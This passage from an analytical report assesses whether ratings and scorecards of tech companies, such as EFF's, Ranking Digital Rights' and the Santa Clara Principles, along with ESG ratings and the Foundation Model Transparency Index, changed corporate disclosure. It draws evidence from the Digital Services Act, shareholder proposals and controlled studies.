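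Fourteen organisations, including RDR, wrote the new text after a consultation that drew nearly 30 detailed submissions from about 18 countries. Rogoff and Maréchal explain in *Santa Clara Principles 2.0* that RDR pressed the coalition to cover targeted advertising. Facebook also commented, arguing that figures on moderators' language skills would reveal less than a description of how it hired and trained them.

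The second edition of the Santa Clara Principles keeps numbers, notice and appeal, now in much more detail and mainly for the largest companies. It adds five general principles for companies of every size:

- respect for human rights and fair procedure
- clear rules
- moderators who understand the local language and culture
- openness about the part governments play in removals
- reliable systems whose decisions the company can explain

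The new text also covers advertisements and any action against a post, including downranking. Companies should now publish how many appeals succeed and how accurate their software is in different languages. Under a separate section, governments should report their own removal requests.

The coalition had also learned from the first round of endorsements, and now called endorsement only a "preliminary step". It asked each platform to publish a plan for every principle, with target dates and the resources it had set aside, and to report on its progress twice a year. Campaigners could check these plans, whereas they had no way to check a company's support for the "spirit" of a document.

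Urman and Makhortykh (2023), in *How transparent are transparency reports?*, used the second edition to compare 13 reports from ten large companies. They found large differences in what companies disclosed, both about government requests and about their own moderation. Telegram, Quora and several Chinese platforms were not in the comparison because they published no reports.

### The Digital Services Act

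By then the European Union had adopted the Digital Services Act, which made many of the same practices compulsory. The act has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to others since February 2024.

| Subject | Santa Clara Principles | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a removal | Notice naming the content, the rule, how the company found it and how to appeal | A "statement of reasons" to the user with similar contents; platforms also send a record of it to a public database |
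| Appeals | Review by a person who took no part in the first decision | A free complaints system, open for at least six months, in which software alone may not decide; users can also go to a certified outside body |
| Figures | A regular report, ideally quarterly | A report at least once a year, or every six months for the largest platforms |
| Penalty for falling short | None | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |

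The law closely resembles the principles, and the timing allows for some influence. The European Commission proposed the law in December 2020, two and a half years after the first edition of the principles. The second edition came after the proposal but could have influenced the negotiations that followed. Regulators and their advisers also knew of the principles. A report on the website of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, draws lessons from them, among other models.

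But the principles and the Act could be similar because both drew on earlier rules. Courts and public offices ordinarily provide notice, reasons and a right of appeal, and the German law required reporting before the principles existed. Showing that the principles shaped the Act would take drafting documents or testimony from the people who negotiated it. If the principles did shape the Act, they influenced companies through legislators, and the companies' endorsements may have had little to do with it.

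In the Santa Clara Principles' *A Note to Regulators*, the coalition warned that states "should not transform the Santa Clara Principles directly into legal mandates". It feared that expensive duties would keep small competitors out of the market and that governments would use the principles as a pretext for restricting speech. It also expected online services to change faster than the rules. The Act partly addresses the first concern by exempting small companies from many of its duties. The coalition was not entirely consistent, however, because in the second edition it asks governments to consider "regulatory and non-regulatory measures" to encourage transparency.

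### Reporting under the law in 2025 and 2026

Since the Act took effect, a platform that explains its removals to European users may be doing so because the law requires it. The explanations cannot be attributed to its earlier endorsement of the principles, because platforms that never endorsed them have the same duties and face the same fines.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines how the eight largest social media platforms in the EU reported in the second half of 2025. Six had endorsed the principles by 2019, counting Twitter's endorsement as X's, and Pinterest and TikTok had not, so the study allows a comparison between endorsers and non-endorsers.

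The endorsers included both the best and the worst platforms at sending records to the public database on time. LinkedIn sent them every day with almost no delay. X, which had already cut back its other disclosures, sent none on 52 days and took a median of 31 days to report a decision. Pinterest stopped sending records for 16 days but soon caught up, and TikTok's median delay was about 18 days. The comparison is rough because it covers only eight platforms, but it shows no sign that endorsers comply better.

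The law has produced far more information than the endorsements did. The eight platforms sent the database about 630 million statements of reasons in those six months. The Commission has also required standard templates since July 2025, which gives researchers the comparable, machine-readable figures that Singh found missing in 2019. An earlier study, Zornetta's *Is The Digital Services Act Truly A Transparency Machine?* (2024), compared 19 large services before and after the reporting duties began and found both progress and persistent problems.

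Many of the new figures contradict one another. Each platform records its removals both in the database and in its own report, and the totals should roughly agree. They were close for Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest when counting removals the platforms made on their own initiative under their own rules. YouTube reported about 30 million such removals outside advertising, but the database held only about 170,000. X reported acting on 388,095 notices of illegal content from users and organisations, but none of those actions appeared in the database.

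The platforms also have to report how accurate their moderation software is in each of the EU's 24 official languages, a breakdown much like the one in the second edition of the principles. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. YouTube's figures implied that its software caught 0.15% of rule-breaking user content but more than 99.9% of rule-breaking advertisements. The 0.15% figure is so low that YouTube may have calculated it differently.

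Trujillo and colleagues found faults in the reporting of all eight platforms. Researchers had identified several of these faults in earlier years. The Commission has opened formal proceedings against major platforms, some for alleged transparency failures. It can demand corrections and impose fines, while EFF could only withhold a star.

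## How investors and campaigners use the scores

A low score changes a policy only if someone the company must answer to uses it. That person is sometimes an employee, as at Telefónica and América Móvil, but can also be an outside investor, campaigner or customer. Of these three outside groups, investors have the most formal power because they can put a proposal to a vote at the company's annual meeting.

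In January 2019, 49 investors endorsed the RDR Index in a statement to the 22 companies it then rated. According to New America's *Ranking Digital Rights Corporate Accountability Index* (2019), the investors said they relied on the index to choose investments and to decide what to raise with companies. The asset manager Robeco had used it in talks with companies about data privacy since 2016. RDR encourages investors to use the index by describing weak policies as business risks. Ranking Digital Rights' *Why should investors care about digital rights?* introduces questions, based on the indicators, that investors can ask any company.

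But investors can endorse an index with little effort, as platforms can with the Santa Clara Principles. Shareholder proposals are better evidence of what investors can achieve, because each contains a specific request and the company has to respond.

### How Verizon and AT&T came to publish transparency reports

The best-documented case is older than the RDR Index. In April 2013, Verizon and AT&T were near the bottom of EFF's chart and neither published a transparency report, but both were doing so by February 2014.

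Trillium Asset Management, a Boston investment firm, filed the Verizon proposal for a client who had held at least $2,000 of Verizon stock for a year. The proposal asked Verizon to report every six months on government requests for customer data. It is included in Jacobson (2014), a file of letters from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The main sponsor of a matching proposal at AT&T was New York State's pension fund, which, according to CBS News' *AT&T Tells SEC It Doesn't Have To Disclose NSA Dealings*, owned more than 15 million AT&T shares. The Nation's *Telecom Shareholders Demand Data on Government Surveillance* reports that the ACLU of Northern California, a civil liberties group that owned shares in both companies, led the drafting.

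| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 November 2013 | Trillium files the Verizon proposal |
| 5 December 2013 | AT&T asks the SEC to let it keep the proposal off its ballot |
| 19 December 2013 | Verizon announces that it will publish a transparency report |
| 20 December 2013 | AT&T announces the same |
| 27 December 2013 | Verizon asks the SEC to let it exclude the proposal, partly because it now plans to report |
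| 22 January 2014 | Verizon publishes its first report |
| 28 January 2014 | Investors withdraw the Verizon proposal |
| 18 February 2014 | AT&T publishes its first report |

Verizon agreed to publish a report on government demands for data 36 days after Trillium filed its shareholder proposal. In *Verizon Heard Us Loud & Clear*, Ozer (2013) recalled that a Verizon executive had mocked internet companies earlier that year for wanting to "grandstand a bit". Ozer, who worked for the ACLU, credited the decision to shareholders and customers, 33,000 of whom had signed a petition. Verizon did not mention the proposal in its announcement. It said there had been "greater focus than ever" on government demands for data, and that it had already released most of the figures over the previous two years. The report therefore required little new disclosure.

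The Snowden disclosures had put both companies under pressure since June, but neither had promised a report in the five months before the proposals. The Justice Department loosened its reporting rules on 27 January, after both companies had announced their reports and Verizon had published. The new rules therefore cannot explain these two decisions, although Threatpost suggested that they were why companies decided to publish.

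But the proposals would probably have failed without the scandal. In 2007 and 2008 the SEC's staff had let AT&T and Verizon exclude similar proposals about giving customer records to the government. Verizon cited those decisions in its letter of 27 December, so it had a fair chance of keeping the new proposal off the ballot without publishing anything. By late 2013, however, refusing to publish would have looked much worse, because Verizon's part in NSA surveillance was front-page news and most large internet companies already published transparency reports.

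Comcast and Time Warner Cable, which the November proposals did not target, also published their first transparency reports in March 2014 (Engadget, *Comcast's first transparency report reveals over 25,000 government data requests*, 2014; Engadget, *Time Warner Cable says 'me too,' issues first transparency report*, 2014). They may have been following Verizon and AT&T. T-Mobile was the last of the four national mobile carriers to publish, in July 2015 (WeLiveSecurity, 2015). The proposals probably brought Verizon's and AT&T's reports forward by between a few months and a year and a half.

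The investors do not seem to have needed EFF's scorecard. Their proposal did not mention it, but named seven internet companies that published transparency reports and said that Verizon did not. EFF may have helped indirectly by making such reports more common among internet companies. When Verizon gave in, EFF promised it a star in the scorecard's next edition.

The proposals added a procedure with deadlines. Verizon could ignore a missing star indefinitely, but by its spring meeting it had to put the proposal to a vote, persuade the SEC to block it or reach an agreement with the investors. The investors also examined the company's report more closely than EFF did. EFF gave a star for publishing a report, while Trillium told Verizon what its report had left out, including how often the company complied with requests and how many accounts they affected. At AT&T, one of the original investors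 submitted another proposal for the 2016 meeting, which the company tried to block, according to Open MIC's *Investors Want AT&T to Clarify Policies on Surveillance Requests*.

### Votes at companies that founders control

Verizon and AT&T had no controlling shareholder, so their managers could not be sure of winning a shareholder vote. Managers at Meta and Alphabet can be sure of winning because the founders hold a class of shares with extra votes. The digital rights group Access Now (2022) calculated that Mark Zuckerberg owned 14% of Meta's shares but had 58% of the votes.

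Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) helped prepare a proposal for Meta's 2022 shareholder meeting that asked for an independent assessment of how the company's targeted advertising affected human rights. RDR's *Meta shareholders push for better governance of human rights risks* describes how Meta tried to have the SEC block the proposal as interference in ordinary business, an argument Verizon had also used. The SEC refused. RDR acknowledged before the vote that Zuckerberg could defeat the proposal on his own.

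The proposal won 23.76% of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment*, a record kept by a network of investors. If Zuckerberg cast 58% of all votes, and cast them against the proposal, at least 56% of the remaining votes were in favour. The table compares this result with others at companies where campaigners and investors were asking for human rights assessments or similar studies.

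| Proposal | Share of all votes | Share without founders or management |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022: targeted advertising | 23.76% | at least 56% (estimate) |
| Alphabet, 2022: data centers in repressive countries | 17.06% | 57.60% |
| Amazon, 2022: facial recognition | 40.3% | 48.7% |

The last two rows are Access Now's figures, and the Alphabet figure depends on whose votes are excluded. Support was 48.97% without current executives' votes, and passed half only when Access Now also excluded those of Larry Page, the co-founder and former chief executive. Large asset managers' votes also explain some of the defeats. Access Now found that BlackRock and Vanguard, which are among the largest owners of all three companies, usually voted as management recommended.

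Ranking Digital Rights called the Meta proposal one of the most successful in the company's history, but support for later versions fell. The 2023 version received 17.02% support (PRI, *Human Rights Impact Assessment of Targeted Advertising at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*), and a 2024 version about the AI systems behind the advertising received 14.45% (PRI, *Human rights impact assessment on AI systems driving targeted advertising at Meta*).

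In 2023 RDR also worked on the first proposal about transparency reporting at Amazon. Two years later, Access Now was still asking Amazon to publish its policies and figures on government demands to restrict content.

Shareholder proposals can still influence a company its founder controls. In 2022 investors withdrew one on stock ownership incentives after Meta promised to adopt parts of it. But Meta could choose which requests to grant, and it did not grant the one for an assessment of its advertising, which brought in nearly all its revenue.

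### Did investors help end Google's FLoC project?

RDR says that a shareholder proposal at Alphabet, Google's parent company, "helped inform" Google's decision to drop Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC). FLoC would have sorted people into large groups by browsing habits, so that advertisers could target a group instead of tracking each person with cookies. RDR helped develop the proposal, which asked for a human rights assessment before FLoC's launch, and the Canadian investor association SHARE filed it. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *Google-Alphabet Shareholders file 11 Proposals for the 2022 Proxy Season* (2022) made the proposal public on 11 January, and Google abandoned FLoC on 25 January.

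The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google announced FLoC's replacement, Topics, on the same day and can hardly have designed it in two weeks. FLoC also had more prominent opponents. EFF had called it a terrible idea in March 2021, and BetaNews' *Google launches Topics API to replace tracking cookies* (2022) reports that WordPress had said it should be treated as a security concern and that DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search company, had moved to block it. Google's announcement, *Get to know the new Topics API for Privacy Sandbox* (Goel, 2022), credited trials and "widespread community feedback". IAPP's *Google changes plans to replace third-party cookies* (2022) cites a Financial Times report that the feedback came from the advertising industry.

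SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2025) claims less than RDR does, saying only that the investors withdrew their proposal after Google dropped FLoC. They met the company three times to discuss it, so Google heard their concerns, but they were probably a minor influence. As far as SHARE knows, Google never did the assessment they had asked for.

SHARE then filed a broader proposal about Google's AI-driven advertising. It won 47.30% of the votes of Class A shares, the ordinary voting shares that the public can buy, in 2023 and 48.1% in 2024. PRI's *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* puts its share of all votes in one of those years at only 18.56%. Alphabet refused to meet the investors in either year. In December 2024, more than 30 institutions managing over $1.5 trillion wrote to ask for the human rights assessment, and Alphabet replied that it was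 "unable to accommodate" a meeting. The proposal's share of all votes fell to 14.29% in 2025, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices at Alphabet*.

### Access Now's letters

Campaigners who own no shares have to rely on publicity. Kogen's interviews showed that many small groups found RDR's data too hard to use, but Access Now has the staff to turn it into specific requests. After most editions of the index, Access Now has written to every rated company, asked for improvements and published the replies.

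| Index edition | Companies contacted | Public replies | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 16 | 12 | August 2016 |
| 2018 | 22 | 12 | October 2018 |
| 2019 | 24 | 10 | March 2020 |
| 2020 | 26 | 11 | July 2021 |
| 2025 | 14 | 2 | October 2025 |

The first two counts come from Ranking Digital Rights' *Companies Respond to RDR's 2015 Corporate Accountability Index* (2016) and *Companies respond to Corporate Accountability Index* (2018), and the others come from Access Now. Although companies had different amounts of time to answer and the 2025 edition covered no telecom companies, the decline looks real. The 2018 letters got 12 replies in about a month, while the 2019 letters got ten in five months.

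The 2019 letters asked each company to reply in public and commit to one specific improvement before the next index. The ten replies cannot all be counted as commitments. Oribhabor (2020), in *Stepping up to the challenge*, said they explained the steps companies took to protect users' rights, and called them "just the first step". Many companies had reported improvements after earlier rounds, but some may have planned these before the letters arrived. Without a count of promises made and kept, the replies are evidence that some companies felt obliged to answer, but only weak evidence that the letters changed what companies did.

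By 20 October 2025, only Meta and Microsoft had replied to Access Now. It had asked Meta to improve its handling of appeals and complaints, and Meta mostly pointed to what it already offered. Microsoft promised to publish a summary of an outside review of its effects on human rights. It had also recently acted on findings about the use of its products for surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Access Now called this a first in the industry, but its recommendation to Microsoft had been about other subjects. Alphabet did not answer Access Now's request for an assessment of its advertising, much like the one SHARE wanted. It had also not acted on SHARE's proposal, which nearly half of its Class A votes had supported.

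### Customers

There is very little evidence that people switch services because of a scorecard. Companies did fear losing customers after the Snowden disclosures, and the Verizon proposal quoted an estimate that the disclosures could cost the US cloud computing industry $21 billion to $35 billion over three years. But that was a forecast of how foreign customers would react to a scandal, so it isn't evidence about the effect of ratings.

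The best indirect evidence comes from small companies that sold privacy. Sonic.net and SpiderOak asked EFF to rate them, and some developers of messaging apps advertised their scores, so they evidently expected some customers to care. Large companies have less reason to worry about losing customers. Someone who leaves WhatsApp loses touch with friends who stay, and most people whom Abu-Salma and colleagues interviewed did not understand the encryption that distinguished good apps from bad ones. T-Mobile went 17 months longer than AT&T without a transparency report, which suggests that it did not expect the delay to lose it many customers.

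### Who can put pressure on AI developers

Investors have the most influence over AI developers that no founder controls. SHARE reports that Microsoft, one such company, published an assessment in June 2023 of how its cloud and AI products affect human rights because shareholders had asked for it. At Meta, which its founder controls, a proposal for a report on the risks of misusing outside data in AI won only 9.93% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. Private companies, including X since its buyout, have no public shareholders to answer to.

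Even a listed company can be hard for investors to influence. Four New York City pension funds sued AT&T for leaving their proposal about workforce data off its ballot. They settled in February, and AT&T agreed to include the proposal, according to the NYC Comptroller's *NYC Pension Funds and AT&T Reach Settlement* (2026).

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. This protects Anthropic both from investors who want it to spend less on safety and from those who want it to do more. Because shareholders choose only a minority of the board, campaigners publicising a poor safety grade would have to persuade the trustees or the directors they elect.

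## What controlled studies of corporate ratings found

Besides the RDR Index, investors use many ratings from commercial agencies that score companies on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. Some studies of these ratings use comparison groups, which the evidence on EFF and RDR lacks. The results are mixed. Firms cut their reported toxic emissions after an agency began rating them, but in an earlier decade, firms that the same agency rated as generous gave less to charity. Studies since 2023 suggest that firms respond mostly by disclosing more.

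### How a comparison group works

Suppose an agency starts rating 40 firms on their pollution and leaves 40 similar firms unrated. The figures in this table are invented.

| Average emissions per firm, in tonnes (invented) | Year before the rating | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 rated firms | 100 | 80 | -20 |
| All 40 unrated firms | 90 | 78 | -12 |
| The 10 dirtiest rated firms | 160 | 120 | -40 |
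| The 10 dirtiest unrated firms | 160 | 130 | -30 |

The rated firms cut their emissions by 20 tonnes, but the unrated firms cut theirs by 12 over the same period, perhaps because of a new law or a recession. The difference, 8 tonnes, is the estimated effect of the rating. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The two groups can start at different levels, but the method assumes that the rated firms would also have cut 12 tonnes without the rating. Researchers can't observe that, so they check whether the two groups' emissions were changing at the same pace before the rating began.

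The ten dirtiest rated firms received poor ratings and then improved by 40 tonnes, but the ratings account for only 10 of those tonnes, because unrated firms that started out equally dirty improved by 30. A firm is more likely to be among the dirtiest in a year when something unusual went wrong, such as a spill, and the next year will probably be better whether or not anyone rates it. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme the next time. Comparing the poorly rated firms with all the unrated firms, which improved by 12 tonnes, would not correct for it.

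Companies' published policies fluctuate less than their emissions do, but a rater's mistakes can cause the same problem. If a rater's oversight makes a company's score too low, as happened with Comcast's EFF score in 2011, the company will tend to score higher next time without changing its policies.

### Toxic emissions after an agency widened its coverage

KLD Research & Analytics, a US agency, began rating companies for socially responsible investors in the early 1990s. It covered mainly large companies until 2001, when it added every member of the Russell 1000, an index of the 1,000 largest listed US firms. In 2003 it added the next 2,000. KLD chose the new firms by their stock market size, not because they had volunteered or because of their environmental record. EFF, by contrast, rated some companies because they or their users had asked to have them rated.

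Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to study several hundred firms. They measured environmental performance by the toxic emissions firms reported to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Newly rated firms with poor ratings tended to cut their emissions more than unrated or better-rated firms did.

Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from poorly rated firms that could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. They concluded that such conditions influence how firms respond. Firms in strictly regulated industries, for example, have more to gain because a poor environmental record can cause trouble with regulators as well as investors.

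Many improvements were cheap. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) lists examples from companies' reports to the EPA. An electronics firm reduced its lead emissions by replacing its solder baths every 24 months instead of every 18. A chemicals firm had its shift supervisors look for leaks every four hours. A company can take such steps within a year of a poor rating, much as an internet company can quickly publish its guidelines for police.

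Sharkey and Bromley examined the same expansion with a sample of 252 firms from 2000 to 2004. They compared each firm with itself over time, which removes the influence of any fixed trait, such as its location. They also accounted for changes in firm size and the general decline in emissions. Firms with poor ratings again cut their emissions more than unrated firms, but so did firms with good, mixed or neutral ratings, and the difference between the two rated groups was not statistically significant. This supports the finding that ratings reduce emissions but casts some doubt on the idea that poor ratings account for most of the effect.

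It also helps address regression to the mean, since chance could make emissions fall at firms that had just had a bad year but not at firms with ordinary or good records.

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. In Sharkey and Bromley's simplest model, a poor rating was associated with emissions about 83% lower than an unrated firm's, and a better rating with emissions about 92% lower. In the same model, a typical firm's emissions fall by more than half every year even without a rating. These steep falls probably result from the model's logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to firms whose emissions get close to zero. On that scale, eliminating a firm's last 1,000 pounds of emissions counts about ten times as much as cutting a million pounds in half.

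### When an agency rates a firm's competitors

Sharkey and Bromley mainly asked whether a firm pollutes less when KLD rates more of its competitors. They had reason to expect this because investors can more easily avoid a poorly rated firm when its competitors are rated too, and firms can copy the practices of competitors with good ratings. An unrated firm may also expect to be rated soon.

The study identified each firm's competitors by comparing product descriptions in companies' annual filings. Each one-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's competitors that KLD rated was associated with an average fall of 6.6% in the firm's emissions. In separate analyses of rated and unrated firms, only the rated firms showed a clear response.

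The results also depended on the industry. The table shows the estimated fall in a firm's emissions for each percentage-point increase in the share of its competitors that KLD rated, calculated from Sharkey and Bromley's coefficients.

| The firm's own rating | Less regulated industries | Highly regulated industries | Less competitive industries | More competitive industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
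| Poor | no clear change | 26% | no clear change | 32% |
| Good, mixed or neutral | 9% | 11% | 7% | 11% |
| Unrated | no clear change | 7% | no clear change | no clear change |

Unrated firms responded to their competitors' ratings only in highly regulated industries, which included mining, chemicals, oil refining and electricity. Sharkey told Chicago Booth Review (2015) that it was "a shock to these firms" when KLD suddenly rated more of their competitors.

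These percentages probably exaggerate the effect for the same reason as before. The figures for poorly rated firms are especially uncertain, because they rest on only about 70 of the 854 yearly observations, which Sharkey and Bromley then divided by industry. They also acknowledge that they could not assign ratings at random, so another trait that some industries shared may explain part of the pattern.

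Still, the pattern fits the technology scorecards. AT&T, Comcast and Verizon had little competition in many areas and remained among EFF's weakest performers. Companies improved their RDR scores most on subjects that new laws covered. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that ratings work better alongside regulation and competition than as a substitute for them.

Unrated firms are also a less reliable comparison group because they responded to the ratings. A similar response may partly explain why companies that EFF first rated in 2014 already scored almost as well as the others.

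### Generous companies that started giving less

A good rating can also backfire. In the early 1990s, KLD rated large US companies on their charitable giving and counted a company as generous if it gave at least 1.5% of its pretax profits. One of KLD's founders hoped the rating would motivate companies below this line to give more.

*Avoiding the Appearance of Virtue* (Lewis and Carlos, 2022) used difference-in-differences to compare companies that KLD rated as generous with those it did not. The sample was 379 firms, according to BYU Marriott (2022), the researchers' business school. Companies with the generous rating cut their giving by about 25%, from an average of more than 2% of profits to about 1.5%, according to Lewis and Carlos's summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*. Companies that missed the rating did not change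 their giving in response.

The companies KLD singled out as generous had been giving more than the others for many years before the rating. This is evidence against regression to the mean, which is an obvious rival explanation because KLD selected companies for unusually large giving. If they had been selected because of one exceptional year, there would have been no earlier gap.

Lewis and Carlos think managers worried about how their investors would react. The dominant view at the time was that a company existed to make money for its shareholders, so being publicly labelled generous could suggest that it was giving away their money. Managers may also have feared that the label would bring more scrutiny. The worry about investors had some basis, since financial analysts and institutional investors did penalise companies with favourable social ratings, although only later.

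Companies just below KLD's threshold did not respond to the rating, which fits Lewis and Carlos's explanation better than the possibility that generous companies learned how little they needed to give to keep it. The generous companies' average did fall to almost exactly the threshold, but if companies had valued the label that much, some of those just below the threshold would probably have given a little more to get it.

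They don't expect the same drop today, because attitudes to corporate giving have changed. But a company may still avoid praise for something its most important audience dislikes. For example, a telecom company may not want its government to see it ranked first for disclosing official censorship.

### Studies since 2023

Newer studies of much larger ESG ratings businesses are less encouraging about changes in practice. *Do Firms Care About ESG Ratings?* (Kiesel and Schnitzler, 2024) examined 6,149 firms worldwide after Refinitiv, a major ratings provider, changed its method in April 2020. Refinitiv had been giving firms half the maximum score for information they did not publish, but the new method gave them zero, as RDR does. About 86% of firms lost points, and the average score fell by 7.8 points out of 100.

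The firms that lost the most points improved the most afterwards. Among those that lost more than ten points, 40% had published a report on sustainability or social responsibility before the change, and more than 80% had done so two years later. The share with a sustainability committee rose from under 40% to 60%. Their scores also rose at S&P Global, a separate ratings provider, so the firms were not just responding to quirks of Refinitiv's method.

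Kiesel and Schnitzler decline to say that Refinitiv's new method caused the increase in disclosure, for two reasons. These firms had already started to disclose more before the method changed, and the firms that lost the most points were also those that had published the least, so they had the most catching up to do.

Refinitiv's change also tended to raise the scores of firms with high carbon emissions, because they already reported thoroughly, while many of the firms that lost points emitted less. Some of the high emitters later reduced their emissions relative to their size, but a lower score can't have been the reason. Anyone who read the new scores as a measure of environmental harm would have been misled, much as users of EFF's messaging scorecard could mistake an audit for a sign of security.

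Other recent studies found similar results. According to Kiesel and Schnitzler, Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2023) studied monthly changes in the criteria of Sustainalytics, another ratings provider, from 2011 to 2019, and found that firms generally responded, but with small efforts that did not affect their operations. *The economic impact of ESG ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2024) found that a downgrade reduced a company's stock returns by 2.37% over the following year. But neither upgrades nor downgrades had a significant effect on how much companies invested in buildings and equipment, and companies changed their ESG practices only in governance. Many of the largest gains in RDR's telecom results for 2026 were also in governance.

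These studies do not refute the earlier work on toxic emissions, because they cover different ratings and a period when many more firms were already rated, and because investment spending is a crude measure of whether a company pollutes less. But they make it risky to assume that companies usually respond to ratings as they did to KLD's expansion. A company's first rating on a problem that is cheap to fix may achieve more than a change to a rating it has had for years.

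### Experiments that ranked organisations by spam

Two randomised experiments tested something much closer to technology scorecards. Both ranked organisations by how much spam their networks sent, often a sign that criminals have taken control of poorly protected computers. An organisation has little incentive to fix this, because the spam mostly harms other people.

He, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations' Outbound Spam Volume?*, ran an experiment with 7,919 US organisations. They wrote security reports that compared each organisation with others in its industry, then shared some reports privately and made others public. The publicised reports significantly reduced spam from organisations that had been sending large amounts. Regression to the mean would have reduced their spam somewhat anyway, but also that of large spammers in the comparison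 group.

In *Information Disclosure and Security Vulnerability Awareness*, Zhuang, Choi and colleagues tried a similar approach with 1,262 firms in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and Macau. They emailed a randomly chosen half of the firms reports on their security, including how they ranked against similar firms, in July, September and November 2017, and sent the other half nothing. Anyone could look up the emailed firms' results on a public website.

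Spam from the firms in the first group fell significantly compared with the others, although the decline was clearest in one of the two spam databases the researchers used. They also counted fake websites hosted on the firms' networks to steal passwords. The ratings had no overall effect on these sites, and only a marginally significant effect among firms that did not provide internet access or web hosting. Because firms in the first group received both emails and public rankings, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement was due to the publicity.

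These experiments are the best tests of whether rating an organisation can improve its security, and they measured practice without relying on organisations' own statements. But many firms may not have known that their computers were sending spam, so a report could help just by telling them. Verizon already knew that it had no transparency report when EFF rated it. The experiments are therefore better evidence about ratings that reveal a technical fault, like *Encrypt the Web*, than about ratings of policies on government requests.

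### What is different about technology scorecards

The emissions studies could use data collected independently of the ratings, which is mostly unavailable for the EFF and RDR scorecards. A 1986 law requires US industrial sites in certain sectors to report their releases of about 650 toxic chemicals if they use more than a set amount, whether or not KLD rates their owners. Researchers therefore had the same kind of emissions data for rated and unrated firms. EFF and RDR publish results only for the companies they rate, and their scores usually serve as both the pressure on a company and the measure of its response.

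The emissions figures are not fully independent, because companies supply them, but the EPA inspects sites and can fine companies that break the reporting rules. Sharkey and Bromley reasoned that if rated firms were inventing their reductions, the reductions should be smaller in states where inspections were more common. They found no such pattern. The test is suggestive at best, because it used the state where each firm had its headquarters, although its factories could be elsewhere, and inspection data from 2009, five years after the study period.

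The EU's public database of removals now offers something similar for content moderation, though it is still too inconsistent for precise comparisons. Repeated scans of rated and unrated companies' mail servers in 2013 and 2014 would have made it much clearer whether EFF's encryption scorecard helped spread STARTTLS.

### A better test of EFF's and RDR's ratings

Neither EFF's own reports nor the 2018 evaluation of RDR compared rated companies with a group of unrated ones. The RDR evaluation relied on testimony from rated companies. Such a comparison is feasible, even for the early years, because the Internet Archive keeps dated copies of old web pages.

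EFF's 2015 notice star would be a good place to start. Researchers could find out whether unrated companies also began promising to notify users after a gag order ended:

1. Choose unrated companies that resembled the rated ones in early 2014 in size, type of business, home country and existing promises to users. Matching on existing promises also guards against regression to the mean.
2. Collect archived copies of both groups' policies at six-month intervals from 2011 to 2017.
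3. Hide the companies' names and the dates from the people who score the policies, so that they can't favour the rated companies.
4. Check that both groups were adopting privacy policies at about the same pace before EFF announced the new requirement.
5. Compare how many companies in each group added the promise, and repeat the comparison for a similar promise that EFF did not score.

The last step would help separate EFF's influence from that of the Snowden disclosures, which should have encouraged both kinds of promise. The main weakness would be the small number of companies. Suppose 12 of 20 rated companies added the promise and only six of 20 unrated ones did. Even if the rating had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in nine. The study could detect a large effect but might easily miss a modest one.

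RDR could do better by choosing companies at random, perhaps in the "flash investigations" it is planning. It could list 100 companies, rate a random 50 in the first year and the rest two years later, and measure all 100 throughout without telling the second group. Every company would eventually get a rating, and the cost would be manageable if RDR used a few indicators instead of all 58.

RDR could also split the first 50 at random, sending one half only a private report and publishing the other half's scores. This would show whether publishing scores has any effect beyond that of a private report.

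## Scoring what AI developers disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The ratings of AI developers have no proper comparison group either. But the Foundation Model Transparency Index has a record of which facts companies first made public while they were being rated, which EFF and RDR mostly lack. In 2024 the average company disclosed new information on about 17 of the index's 100 questions. The average score fell sharply in the next edition, although about two-thirds of the fall came from rating a different set of companies.

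A foundation model, such as GPT-4, Claude or Llama, is a large AI model trained on a broad range of data so that it can serve as the basis for many products. The researchers who launched the index wanted to encourage developers to share more about how they build and release these models, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). They thought companies were becoming more secretive, and Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives OpenAI as their example.

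### One hundred yes-or-no questions

Each indicator is a question about a developer or its flagship model, and the developer earns one point or none. "Upstream" indicators cover the data, labor and computing power that go into a model. "Model" indicators cover its properties, abilities, risks and release. "Downstream" indicators cover how people use it and what rules the developer sets. These are some of the questions from 2025, in simplified wording, with the number of companies that earned the point:

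| Group | Does the developer disclose... | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | how much computing power the final training run used? | 2 |
| Model | the results of risk tests, at the time of release? | 4 |
| Model | how it protects the model's weights from theft? | 8 |
| Model | how far the training data overlaps with the tests of the model's abilities? | 0 |
| Downstream | which uses it allows and forbids? | 13 |

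Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, like RDR, gives points for disclosure, so a developer could earn the point for risk tests by publishing alarming results. The AI Safety Index grades the safety practices themselves.

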